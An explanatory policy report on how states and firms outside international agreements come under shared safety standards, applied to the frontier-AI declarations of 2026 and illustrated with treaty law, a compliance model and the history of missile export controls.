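# Bringing states and firms that have not signed an agreement under shared safety standards

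## Staying outside an agreement and following it anyway

International agreements set common technical rules for such things as missile exports, nuclear material, refrigerant gases and the testing of AI models. Governments and companies outside an agreement often follow its rules anyway. A government that never joined may write the rules into its own law. Another government may accept that country's safeguards and open trade with it in return, or the country's companies may comply because their customers or a foreign regulator require it. There are examples in arms control, environmental treaties, aviation and data protection. This now matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because the United States and China, which lead the field, both stayed out of the main declaration other governments made on it in September 2026.

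An *outsider* is a state or firm that has not joined the agreement. *Holdouts* are outsiders that could join but decline to. Other outsiders want to join but cannot, or have never been asked. It is useful to know which kind a state is, because persuasion will not bring in a state that the members themselves keep out.

### How a state or firm becomes a member

A state that signs a treaty has usually not yet accepted its rules. Signing shows that the state agrees to the text and may go further. It becomes a *party*, bound by the rules, once it ratifies the treaty (gives its formal consent, in many countries after a vote in parliament) and the treaty has entered into force. A state that never signed can usually become a party by acceding. A state that has signed but not ratified is still an outsider, but it has a light duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the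 1969 treaty that codifies how treaties work. Until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, it must not defeat the object and purpose of the treaty it signed.

An informal regime has no treaty to ratify. In the Missile Technology Control Regime, for instance, governments agree on common guidelines for exporting missiles and their components, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. The members decide by consensus whom to admit, so even a willing state with a good record can remain outside for years. Such a state can still formally promise to apply the guidelines, which makes it an *adherent*.

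Endorsing a declaration is the least demanding step. A head of government or chief executive puts their name to a text, making a political or moral commitment that no court will enforce. Firms can do this too, although they cannot become parties to a treaty between states. Diplomats sometimes call a state that has signed a treaty a "signatory", but the word is better kept for codes and pledges, so that nobody mistakes a name on a declaration for a legal obligation.

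### What a treaty can do to a state that has not joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. Articles 35 and 36 set very different consent rules for obligations and rights.

Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates an obligation for a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Silence does not count as acceptance, nor do years of conduct that fits the rule. Article 36 also requires that the parties intend to grant a right, but the law presumes the third state's assent unless the state indicates otherwise or the treaty provides otherwise. A state that uses the right must respect the conditions attached to it. Members can therefore offer an outsider a conditional benefit more easily than they can impose a duty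 on it, and most arrangements that bring outsiders under a standard work roughly by offering such a benefit.

A treaty rule can bind states that have not consented to it if it becomes customary international law, a possibility that Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves open. Custom binds states generally, and it forms when enough of them follow a rule in the belief that the law requires it. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, yet the State Department regards many of its provisions as custom. Technical standards for AI are poor candidates to become custom, because custom tends to form slowly around stable rules and a test threshold for a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

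The third-state rule does not stop members from refusing to sell to an outsider or setting conditions for access to their markets, though trade agreements may limit these measures. The rule also applies only to states. A firm comes under a standard through the law of a country where it operates, through a contract, or by its own choice.

### Three routes

*Bilateral recognition* is one government's decision, usually agreed with the outsider, to treat the outsider's safeguards as meeting the standard and to grant benefits in return. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States and other suppliers opened civil nuclear trade with it in 2008 after it agreed to international inspection of the reactors it designated as civilian. The idea has come up for AI, but reports don't show that it has produced an agreement. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban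 on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks in June 2026 between technology executives and leaders of the G7 group of large advanced economies. The United States had blocked foreign nationals from using the most advanced models, and President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted to explore deployment through "trusted partners". This would amount to recognition if partners were chosen for their safeguards rather than only for their friendship, as in ordinary alliance politics.

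In *unilateral adoption*, an outsider chooses to apply the standard without being promised anything in return. The United States has never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but President Reagan declared in 1983 that the country would act in accordance with the convention's balance of interests on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation and overflight. The weakness of this approach is that a later government is free to drop the policy.

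The third route is *market pressure*, which comes from buyers, insurers, banks or the need for access to a regulated market. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) gives a clear example in AI: firms that made a non-binding pledge in Washington can still be fined up to 3% of global turnover if they break the European Union's rules. Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. An American developer can escape the rules by leaving the European market, but few will want to. This pressure lasts only while the market is worth more to the firm than the cost of compliance.

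Following a standard is different from happening to meet it. A country in which nobody trains frontier models satisfies any rule on testing them before release, because it has nothing to test. A laboratory may run the tests that a declaration calls for because its business customers want the results, and it may stop when they lose interest. The useful check is whether the outsider's conduct would change if the standard changed. Good evidence that it would is a domestic rule that refers to the standard, a change of practice soon after the standard's publication, updates when the members amend it, or compliance when breaking the rule would have benefited the outsider. Agreement in principle is weaker evidence because it concerns opinion rather than conduct.

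### Who was outside what in AI in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

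Press counts of the original signatories vary. The official announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland and the President of the European Commission. Some reports give 21 countries because they count the EU as one. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted the absence of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

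The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that nine more countries signed shortly afterwards, but that the United States and China still had not signed in late October. France's status is unclear. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called it a non-signatory, which was correct at the launch, but France may have been among the nine later signatories, which The Independent Singapore's article does not name. Some of the confusion probably comes from a second text with a similar name, the Paris Call, which France hosted and signed in November. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up on 28 October, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, but taking part did not amount to endorsing the original text. The organisers'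 own list is the place to check France's position on a given date.

The Norwegian professor Morten Goodwin said that the Call for Control had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). It is not binding, and according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it creates no UN agency or mandatory testing regime and specifies no thresholds. The lack of thresholds matters more for outsiders than the lack of penalties, because a government that wanted to follow the call from outside would not find in it which tests to require or what result should stop a release.

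Britain had not joined at the launch but has worked with Norway, one of the initiators. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers who met on 12 November agreed to explore closer cooperation, including how the two countries' AI bodies could exchange practice on testing and evaluation. This falls short of recognition because neither government found that the other's safeguards met a standard or granted a benefit on that basis.

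The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a pledge by companies. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the firms that signed it with President Trump as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) describes a single page with four layers of safety controls, no penalties and no timeline. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to accounts cited by Stan, the text was drafted by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the firms that signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Both companies are outsiders to the accord,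 and they are holdouts if they had the chance to sign and turned it down, which their attendance makes likely but does not prove.

In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would be based in the city. The Chinese government said its aims were to promote cooperation on innovation, widen developing countries' access to AI, and coordinate governance rules and technical standards. States usually found international organisations by treaty. If they do so here, membership would be a legal status, unlike a signature on the Call for Control, though much more work would be needed to get from a founding charter to a technical standard for frontier models. The 2025 proposal doesn't show which states are members in late 2026, so membership needs checking before anyone describes a state as outside the organisation.

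The newest of these instruments is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories, and the text remains open to others. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This wording lets each country decide much of what the standards require. Consistent with this, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) adds that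 the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared risk limits. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign.

The table sets the three declarations of autumn 2026 side by side. A dash means that the text was addressed to others.

| | Call for Control (21 September) | White House accord (29 September) | Paris Call (9 November) |
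|---|---|---|---|
| United States | outside | president signed | took part, did not sign |
| China | outside | – | outside |
| France | outside at launch | – | signed |
| United Kingdom | outside at launch | – | took part, not on the list |
| Canada, Finland, Norway, Netherlands, Bahrain | signed | – | signed |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | – | signed | signed |
| Microsoft | – | attended, did not sign | signed |
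| Google, Meta | – | signed | outside |

Microsoft has not signed in Washington but has signed in Paris, while Google and Meta have done the reverse. China also joins some agreements. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes it among the signatories of the statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. A state or firm may therefore decline to sign because it dislikes the rules or because it thinks they do not go far enough.

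As of mid-November 2026, there appears to be no binding multilateral treaty that sets technical standards for frontier AI. The closest treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no test methods or capability thresholds for frontier models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) recounts that the UN brought its 193 member states to Geneva in July 2026 for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States and China have since agreed to a dialogue of their own. Both are forums for discussion. Because there is no single AI agreement, a claim that a government or company is an outsider needs to name the instrument and give the date of the list of signatories it relies on.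 It also needs to consider whether the instrument is specific enough for anyone to follow.

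## Finding out why an outsider stays out and who depends on whom

Before choosing how to bring an outsider in, a negotiator needs to know why it stays out. Offering money, for example, will not win over a government that fears inspectors. The negotiator also needs to know what the outsider and the members would each lose if the members cut the outsider off, since closing a market will not hurt a company that sells nothing there.

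### Reasons for staying out

Cost is usually the easiest reason for staying out to address. Complying may require new laboratories, trained staff or the withdrawal of a profitable product, and members can pay part of the cost, lend experts or allow a longer deadline. A high cost does not always lead to refusal. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001), a study of how financial rules spread from the largest financial centres to the rest of the world, gives the example of Indonesia. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia began to phase in the international minimum for bank capital at an estimated cost of nearly 15% of GDP, although it expected to recover much of this by selling the rescued banks.

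Some outsiders accept the rules but distrust the inspections. A government may fear that inspectors will collect military secrets, and an AI developer may fear that outside evaluators will leak its model. Subsidies don't address these fears. The remedy is to limit what inspectors see while still letting them check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this through "managed access", which lets a state cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter.

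A free-rider benefits from other countries' compliance without complying itself. Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Global Collective Action*, explains the temptation using cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, where every country gains equally from its partners' cuts and no authority can force it to contribute. A free-rider will accept reassurance and technical help and still stay out. Members have to offer a benefit that only compliant states receive, or penalize those that do not comply.

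An outsider with a rival standard has already spent money on different rules and may think they are better. Members can seek a finding of equivalence, which means that different rules or tests give the same level of protection, or they can negotiate a common text. If the outsider is large, demanding that it drop its standard is likely to fail.

Finally, the members may themselves be keeping the outsider out, as happens in regimes that admit new members by consensus. The members can then solve the problem by admitting the state, accepting it as an adherent, or recognising its safeguards without giving it a vote.

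Governments don't always give their real reason for staying out. One that wants to free-ride may cite cost or sovereignty instead, because those are respectable reasons to give in public. One way to test a stated reason is to offer a remedy for it. If a government that complained of cost turns down full funding, cost was probably not the main obstacle. Britain said it refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit statement partly because the text lacked practical clarity, so offering a more precise text would have tested that explanation. Such tests cost less than sanctions, so it makes sense to try them first.

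### How much the members need the outsider

An outsider's absence leaves some standards working well but makes others nearly worthless. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts international problems by whose contribution decides the result. He focuses mainly on global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them.

When a good depends on a *single best effort*, one capable country or a small group can supply it for everybody. Deflecting an asteroid is the standard example. An outsider that could not have contributed much does no harm by staying out, but if the outsider has the only suitable rocket, everyone depends on it.

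In a *weakest link* problem, the result depends on whoever does least. Smallpox could spread again from any country where it still circulated, so eradication had to succeed in every one. Members therefore cannot ignore even a small or poor outsider. The weakest contributor is often unable to do more rather than unwilling, so help may achieve more than threats.

In problems of *aggregate efforts*, the outcome depends on the sum of every country's contribution. Each country's emissions, for example, count in proportion to their size, so a large outsider matters a great deal and a small one hardly at all. Free-riding is a particular danger here because no single country's contribution decides the outcome. Barrett (1999) compares problems of this kind to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if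 both cooperated.

Barrett distinguishes *mutual restraint*, in which states agree on what not to do, from *coordination*, in which they agree on what to do and mainly need to do it the same way. Under mutual restraint, states are tempted to break the rule while others keep it. That temptation is much weaker under coordination, because a country that uses a different format from everyone else mostly inconveniences itself. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, concludes that states find it relatively easy to coordinate but struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements.

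An AI agreement can contain several of these problems at once. If one institute publishes a good test for dangerous capabilities, every government can use it, which makes the test a single best effort. A common format for publishing results, like the one the Paris Call promises, is a coordination problem and probably needs no penalties. A rule against releasing models that fail a test is mutual restraint with a weak link, because if one developer lets anyone download a dangerous model, the restraint of the others loses much of its value. An outsider may therefore accept the format quickly but resist the release rule for years, so it is better to diagnose each obligation separately.

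### When members can go ahead alone

In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber asks why governments join arrangements that leave them worse off. He answers that the beneficiaries often have "go-it-alone power", meaning they would gain from the arrangement even if the losers stayed out.

Gruber (2001), in *Globalization and Political Conflict*, explains the mechanism using open markets. At first every country restricts trade. Some countries then open their markets to one another because they profit whether or not anyone else joins. A country that preferred the old situation can no longer return to it. It dislikes opening its own market, but it dislikes staying outside the new one more, so it joins. It does so voluntarily, in the sense that nobody threatened it, but it is still worse off than before the others opened their markets.

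Gruber's main examples are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he argues that the governments of Mexico and Canada joined NAFTA without being bullied, although they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" it. That reading is open to dispute, since Mexico's president himself sought trade talks with Washington in 1990, but the mechanism does not depend on this case alone.

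A negotiator can test for go-it-alone power by asking whether the members would still want the standard if the outsider never joined. If they would, they can start without the outsider, and moving first may change the outsider's choice. If the standard is useless without the outsider, as a release rule would be if it left out the leading developers, the members don't have this power. The outsider may have it instead, since a state or firm that profits from carrying on alone can leave the members to adjust.

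Gruber's argument also implies that an outsider's compliance shows only that complying was better than its remaining alternatives, not that it thinks the rules are fair. A government that complied for lack of an alternative may well stop when one appears.

### When large markets converge

Simmons considers a world with one dominant regulator, the United States, often acting with Britain. She assumes that the dominant regulator changes its rules for domestic reasons and won't reverse them even if foreigners object. What happens next depends on whether other regulators have an incentive to copy the new rule, and on how much the dominant regulator is harmed if they don't.

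| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by differing |
|---|---|---|
| **Differing harms the dominant centre** | Bank capital: markets spread the rule and an international body gives technical help | Money laundering: the rule spreads through political pressure, usually organised by an international body |
| **Differing does little harm** | Accounting for share listings: markets spread the rule with little government effort | Little pressure and little convergence |

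Rules on bank capital, the owners' funds that absorb a bank's losses, spread with little coercion. The American and British central banks agreed on a common approach, and in December 1987 the central banks of the G-10, a group of rich economies, adopted guidelines based on it through the Basel Committee. Countries with no obligation to follow the guidelines also followed them. In a 1994 survey of 129 countries, 92% reported using a similar method. Simmons acknowledges that such figures may be exaggerated, and it is easier to write a rule into a banking code than to make weak banks obey it. Still, banks had a reason to want the rule, because lenders trust a bank less if its regulator looks lax.

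The incentives were the opposite for money laundering, because stricter reporting in the United States made secrecy elsewhere more valuable. A 1988 American law, the Kerry Amendment, required the Treasury to negotiate with other countries to have their banks record cash deposits above $10,000, and let the president cut uncooperative banks off from the American payment clearing system. The threat had little effect because the Treasury opposed it and officials feared that other countries would retaliate against American banks or build their own clearing systems.

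Industrial countries then created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. Its members review one another's laws, and it publicly names jurisdictions with inadequate rules and urges banks to avoid them. Turkey changed its law under this pressure. By 2001, Simmons reported that countries' rules had converged, though not completely. The comparison suggests that a group can sometimes make a threat that even a dominant state cannot carry out alone, because business has fewer places to go and retaliation falls on more than one country.

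The American regulator needed to do very little to get foreign firms to use American accounting rules. It required the rules for firms listed on American exchanges, and foreign firms that wanted American investors accepted the expense. For 1993, the German carmaker Daimler-Benz reported a profit of DM615 million under German rules and a loss of DM1.8 billion under American ones.

Daniel Drezner argues that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation (*Cato Unbound*, 2007, summarising his book *All Politics Is Global*). He defines great powers by the size of their markets, and at the time he counted two, the United States and the European Union. He expects them to agree when the gains from common rules exceed the costs of changing the rules they already have. These costs are highest where farmers, workers or firms cannot easily move into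 another business and so fight to keep the existing rules.

When the United States and the EU both wanted stricter financial rules, they set them in small clubs, where developing countries could not block them. They disagreed on genetically modified crops, and each promoted its own standard. Neither persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between them. The United States dominated production of these crops and Europe had a huge consumer market, but neither could use its advantage to force its standard on the other.

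A third possibility is that governments agree only on wording. *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), a reply to Drezner in Cato Unbound, uses his term "sham standards" for rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. Bringing an outsider under such a standard achieves nothing.

Calling agreement among the large markets "sufficient" seems too strong to me as a general rule, because a weak link such as a heavily sanctioned state may have little need of them. But Drezner's argument does suggest a useful order of work, starting with agreement among the large markets. If they disagree, an outsider shut out of one can sell in another, and the threat of exclusion is much weaker. China's market is now large enough to count, so a common AI standard has to satisfy more large governments than Drezner originally had to consider.

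### A simple model of compliance and exclusion

These arguments can be put into two conditions. Suppose an outsider that complies pays a cost C and receives B, the benefits of recognition. If it refuses, the members exclude it with probability p, and exclusion costs it L. Refusal then costs pL on average, while compliance costs C minus B. The outsider does better by complying when

pL + B > C

The probability p depends on the members' own interests. Let H be the harm they avoid by excluding the outsider, and D their own loss from doing so. They exclude only when

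H > D

Simmons has a similar condition, that a dominant state can reasonably spend political resources as long as they don't exceed the harm it suffers. Meeting the condition does not guarantee exclusion. Members may fail to detect a breach or may quarrel about the response, so p can be well below 1 even when H is larger than D.

The three illustrative cases below use invented numbers, and only their relative sizes matter. The first two cases assume that H exceeds D.

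| | Dependent exporter | Large firm | Technology holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exclusion, p | 0.8 | 0.3 | near 0 |
| Loss from exclusion, L | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Benefits of recognition, B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of complying, C | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| pL + B | 90 | 70 | about 10 |
| Result | complies | complies, narrowly | stays out |
| p needed for compliance | above 0.30 | above 0.25 | above 0.33 |

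The dependent exporter sells mostly to members who can easily buy elsewhere, and it would comply even if the chance of exclusion fell by half. The large firm has more to lose, but it has good lawyers and members may not catch it. If members detect half of breaches and act on 60% of those, p is 0.3. If they detect only one in three, p drops to 0.2, the left side falls to 50, and the firm stops complying. With this firm, members would do better to spend money on detection than on a heavier penalty that they rarely apply.

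The technology holder supplies a technology that the members need and cannot soon obtain elsewhere. Exclusion would cost it 150, and compliance would cost it 60. If it were certain of exclusion, the left side would be 160 and it would comply. But excluding it would cost the members 300 and spare them harm worth only 120. The outsider can work this out too, so it expects them to back down. With p near zero, the left side is little more than the recognition benefit of 10, which is less than the 60 that compliance would cost, so the outsider stays out.

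The threat is unlikely to work, because the outsider's decision depends on what the members would do if it refused, and they would still lose 300 by carrying out the threat. Members might be tempted to make it anyway, since they would not have to carry it out if it worked.

The members can change the result in several ways. They can raise B above 60, or reduce C below 10 by paying for compliance or accepting equivalent safeguards. They can bring D below 120 by building stocks or finding other suppliers, which may take years. They can also look for a narrower penalty, such as withdrawing only government contracts. Suppose this costs the outsider 70 and the members 20, and avoids harm worth 30. The members then have a reason to act, and if p rises to 0.8, the left side is 66 and the outsider complies. This works only if the outsider depends on something the members can withhold at little loss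 to themselves.

Sometimes the members gain as a group from exclusion but one of them does not. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled a climate agreement whose members threaten to stop trading with free-riders. In some of their numerical cases, the embargo would hold the agreement together but the threat was not credible. Payments among the members made it credible in some of those cases. Suppose H is 120 and D is 90, so the group gains 30. One member avoids harm of 40 but loses 70, so it refuses to take part. The other avoids 80 and loses 20. If the second pays the first 35, both come out ahead. Such payments could not make the threat against the technology holder credible, because the group as a whole would lose by carrying it out.

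The first condition also assumes that compliance protects the outsider from exclusion. If members might exclude it anyway, for political reasons or because they keep adding demands, compliance only lowers the chance of exclusion from p to q. The outsider then complies when (p − q)L + B exceeds C. For the dependent exporter, a q of 0.5 reduces that sum from 90 to 40, which no longer exceeds its cost. A promise not to exclude outsiders that comply can therefore matter as much as the threat to exclude those that don't.

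### What the model leaves out

A bad reputation can harm an outsider without any decision by the members. If investors withdraw from a badly regulated bank, no government has to weigh H against D. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds strong reputational incentives in low- and lower-middle-income countries, where large banks and regulators want to look good to foreign investors and regulators. The model should count this effect in B or as a separate loss that follows refusal. Reputation can also favour refusal, because lax rules attract some customers. In the 1990s, for example, the Seychelles offered anonymity and immunity from prosecution to anyone who put more than $10 million into approved schemes.

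The incentive to comply also changes as others comply. As more countries adopted the bank capital rules, the remaining ones looked worse and came under more pressure to adopt them. But when countries gave up bank secrecy, they left more business for those that kept it. Early success may therefore make the last holdouts easier to persuade if buyers want the safeguard, or harder if buyers want to avoid it.

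Retaliation raises D, but members often forget to count it. An outsider cut off from one market may retaliate in another where it is stronger. *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* finds that sanctions can enlarge a coalition that is already large, while retaliation can destabilise a small one. Eichner and Pethig also found cases in which an embargo was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. A small group should therefore probably recruit more members before it threatens anyone. Exclusion also gives the outsider a reason to find other customers and suppliers, so L may shrink after the first use. American officials feared this would happen with payment clearing.

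Domestic politics affects which costs a government takes into account. Drezner's adjustment costs fall on particular groups, and a well-organised group can block a rule that would benefit the country as a whole. A leader facing an election may give little weight to an export loss that comes two years later, or may gain votes by defying foreign pressure. Predictions based on national totals for L and C can therefore be wrong.

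Interests may be divided within an outsider country or firm. Suppose a country's exporters would bear the whole loss of 100 from exclusion, while its defence ministry would bear the compliance cost of 40 and receive none of the benefits. If the ministry has a veto, the country stays out even though complying would be better for it overall. A useful offer would then address the ministry's concern, perhaps by keeping inspectors away from military sites. Members have the same problem, as the Treasury's opposition to the Kerry Amendment showed. It helps to do the calculation separately for each ministry or company that could block a decision, using a low and a high estimate for every quantity. If the answer changes between a quantity's low and high estimates, that quantity needs a better estimate.

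## Writing a bilateral understanding: missile technology and Cold War export controls

When a country outside an agreement promises to follow its rules, the wording affects what the promise covers. For example, a promise about complete missiles does not cover missile parts, and rules added after a promise is made may fall outside it. Countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have long made such promises. American law punishes foreign firms for certain missile exports but exempts those whose countries have an understanding with the United States, which has given outsiders a reason to negotiate. China, Israel and India all did so, with different results.

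### What the regime asks of an exporter

Seven industrial countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987, and it now has 35 members, which it calls partners. A technical annex lists the items that the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* cover.

Category I of the annex covers the most dangerous items, which are complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and major subsystems such as engines and guidance sets. Governments should refuse almost all exports of these items and may never license the export of factories for making them. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) cites Richard Speier, an American negotiator, who explained that a fairly unsophisticated nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms and that 300 kilometres was the strategic distance in the most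 compact regions where nuclear use seemed likely. Category II covers less sensitive items, many with civilian uses, and governments judge these exports case by case.

If an export could contribute to a system for delivering weapons of mass destruction, the exporting government must first get assurances from the recipient's government. The recipient promises to use the item only for the stated purpose and not to copy it or pass it on without consent. Governments must also be able to require a licence for unlisted goods that may be intended for such a system.

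The guidelines welcome any state that adheres to them but offer non-members nothing in return. According to the MTCR, even members gain no right to buy technology from one another, and the regime has no procedure for verifying compliance. The United States supplied an incentive through its own sanctions law.

### How American law rewards an adherent

The U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* requires the president, unless an exception applies, to sanction any foreign person or company that knowingly exports controlled items to a missile programme in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent". The severity of the sanctions depends on the item.

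| Export | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Category II item | For two years, no US government contracts for missile equipment and no licences to receive it |
| Category I item | For at least two years, no US government contracts of any kind and no licences for anything on the US Munitions List |
| An export that substantially contributed to a missile programme | In addition, no imports of the firm's products into the United States for at least two years |

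The statutory definition of "MTCR adherent", printed with the U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents*, covers countries that participate in the regime and countries that control the same items, by the regime's criteria and standards, under an international understanding to which the United States is a party. The legal term is therefore wider than the ordinary sense of "adherent", because it includes members. But it leaves out a country that copies the regime's annex into its own law without such an understanding with the United States.

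Suppose a company sells Category II guidance parts to a missile programme in a country that is not an MTCR adherent. If the company's own country is also not an adherent, the company faces the two-year penalty even if its government licensed the sale. If its country is an adherent, a valid licence protects it unless it got the licence by fraud. A company that sold without a licence can still avoid the penalty if its government prosecutes it or finds it innocent, and the president certifies to Congress that the United States is satisfied with the prosecution or with the basis for the finding. Sales to a buyer in an MTCR adherent are also exempt, so an adherent can import missile technology without exposing its suppliers to American penalties.

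In 1999, Congress added the certification requirement and narrowed the definition for understandings concluded after 1 January 2000. The outsider must now either specifically agree not to export controlled items that contribute to missile programmes in countries that are not MTCR adherents, or accept that the United States may still impose the usual sanctions when such exports take place. The second form suits an outsider that wants the status but whose control over its own firms is in doubt. Unlike a snapback, it ends nothing automatically, and the president may decide not to act. Understandings made before 2000, such as Israel's, do not have to meet the newer test.

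When the United States makes a country an MTCR adherent, the president must send Congress the text of the understanding and an assessment of the country's record. The intelligence services must separately report any credible information that the country made sanctionable transfers in the previous two years. These reports make it awkward to recognise a government as an adherent while its firms are still selling missile technology.

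The law also lets the president waive sanctions on a product essential to US national security if the firm is its only reliable source and a substitute cannot be developed in time. Other exceptions cover spare parts and essential components. A firm that controls a key technology is therefore less likely to face sanctions than one whose products are easy to replace.

### China's promises and what they left out

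In June 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese state companies over missile technology for Pakistan. That November, Chinese officials told the visiting Secretary of State, James Baker, that China would observe the MTCR guidelines if the sanctions ended. They confirmed this in writing in early 1992, and Washington lifted the sanctions in March. The promise did not clearly cover the annex and provided no way to check compliance. The two governments also disagreed about the M-11, a missile China advertised with a range just under 300 kilometres. American officials placed it in Category I because it could fly farther with a lighter warhead.

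Accounts differ on what China then sent to Pakistan. Spector lists a Chinese decision in 1992 not to transfer M-11 and M-9 missiles as one of the regime's successes. The Arms Control Association's 2005 article *China's Export Controls* says China transferred both types in the 1990s. The American sanctions of August 1993 don't settle the matter, because they punished the shipment of Category II items related to the M-11, a lesser offence than sending complete missiles.

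China and the United States addressed the M-11 in a joint statement in October 1994. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the United States lifted its 1993 sanctions. The word "inherently" meant that the promise covered any missile with that capability, even if its advertised range was shorter. But the ban applied only to complete missiles, not to components or production technology. China had also accepted only the 1987 version of the guidelines, without the major changes that members had made since. Spector describes how members extended the rules to missiles for chemical and biological weapons and began to require licences for any missile with a range of 300 kilometres, whatever its payload.

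In 1996 American newspapers reported intelligence findings that China was helping Pakistan build a missile factory. The guidelines rule out exporting a factory for Category I missiles, but the 1994 ban, read literally, did not.

China's promise of November 2000 was broader. China said it had no intention of helping any country, in any way, to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The words "in any way" covered components, but the promise still left out cruise missiles. China also promised to publish a control list that would include items with civilian uses. In return, the United States waived sanctions for past Chinese assistance to Pakistan and Iran, and agreed to resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. The two sides had not settled whether the promise applied to contracts already signed. China held that it did not, and the United States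 disagreed. In September 2001 Washington sanctioned a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile programme, and satellite licensing did not resume.

China published its missile export regulations and control list in August 2002. The Arms Control Association's article calls the list virtually identical to the MTCR annex. The regulations also forbid exporting unlisted goods if the exporter knows or should know that they are for a weapons programme. The regulations do not appear to have come with a waiver of American sanctions. They gave Chinese officials a law to use against companies, but officials enforced it unevenly. They took a narrow view of what counted as a military use, especially for exports to countries such as Iran. The rules on brokers and goods in transit were weak, and China did not publish how many licences it refused. Washington sanctioned the state arms company NORINCO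 in May 2003 and again in late 2004, when it also sanctioned China Great Wall Industry Corporation.

China applied to join the MTCR in July 2004. Members failed to agree on the application that October, and the following year they decided not to take it up. According to the Arms Control Association, Russian and British officials were more willing than US officials to credit China with progress, but all the members thought it still had much to do. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) reports that Russia backed Chinese membership in 2008, while the United States, among others, opposed it. The application has stalled for lack of consensus.

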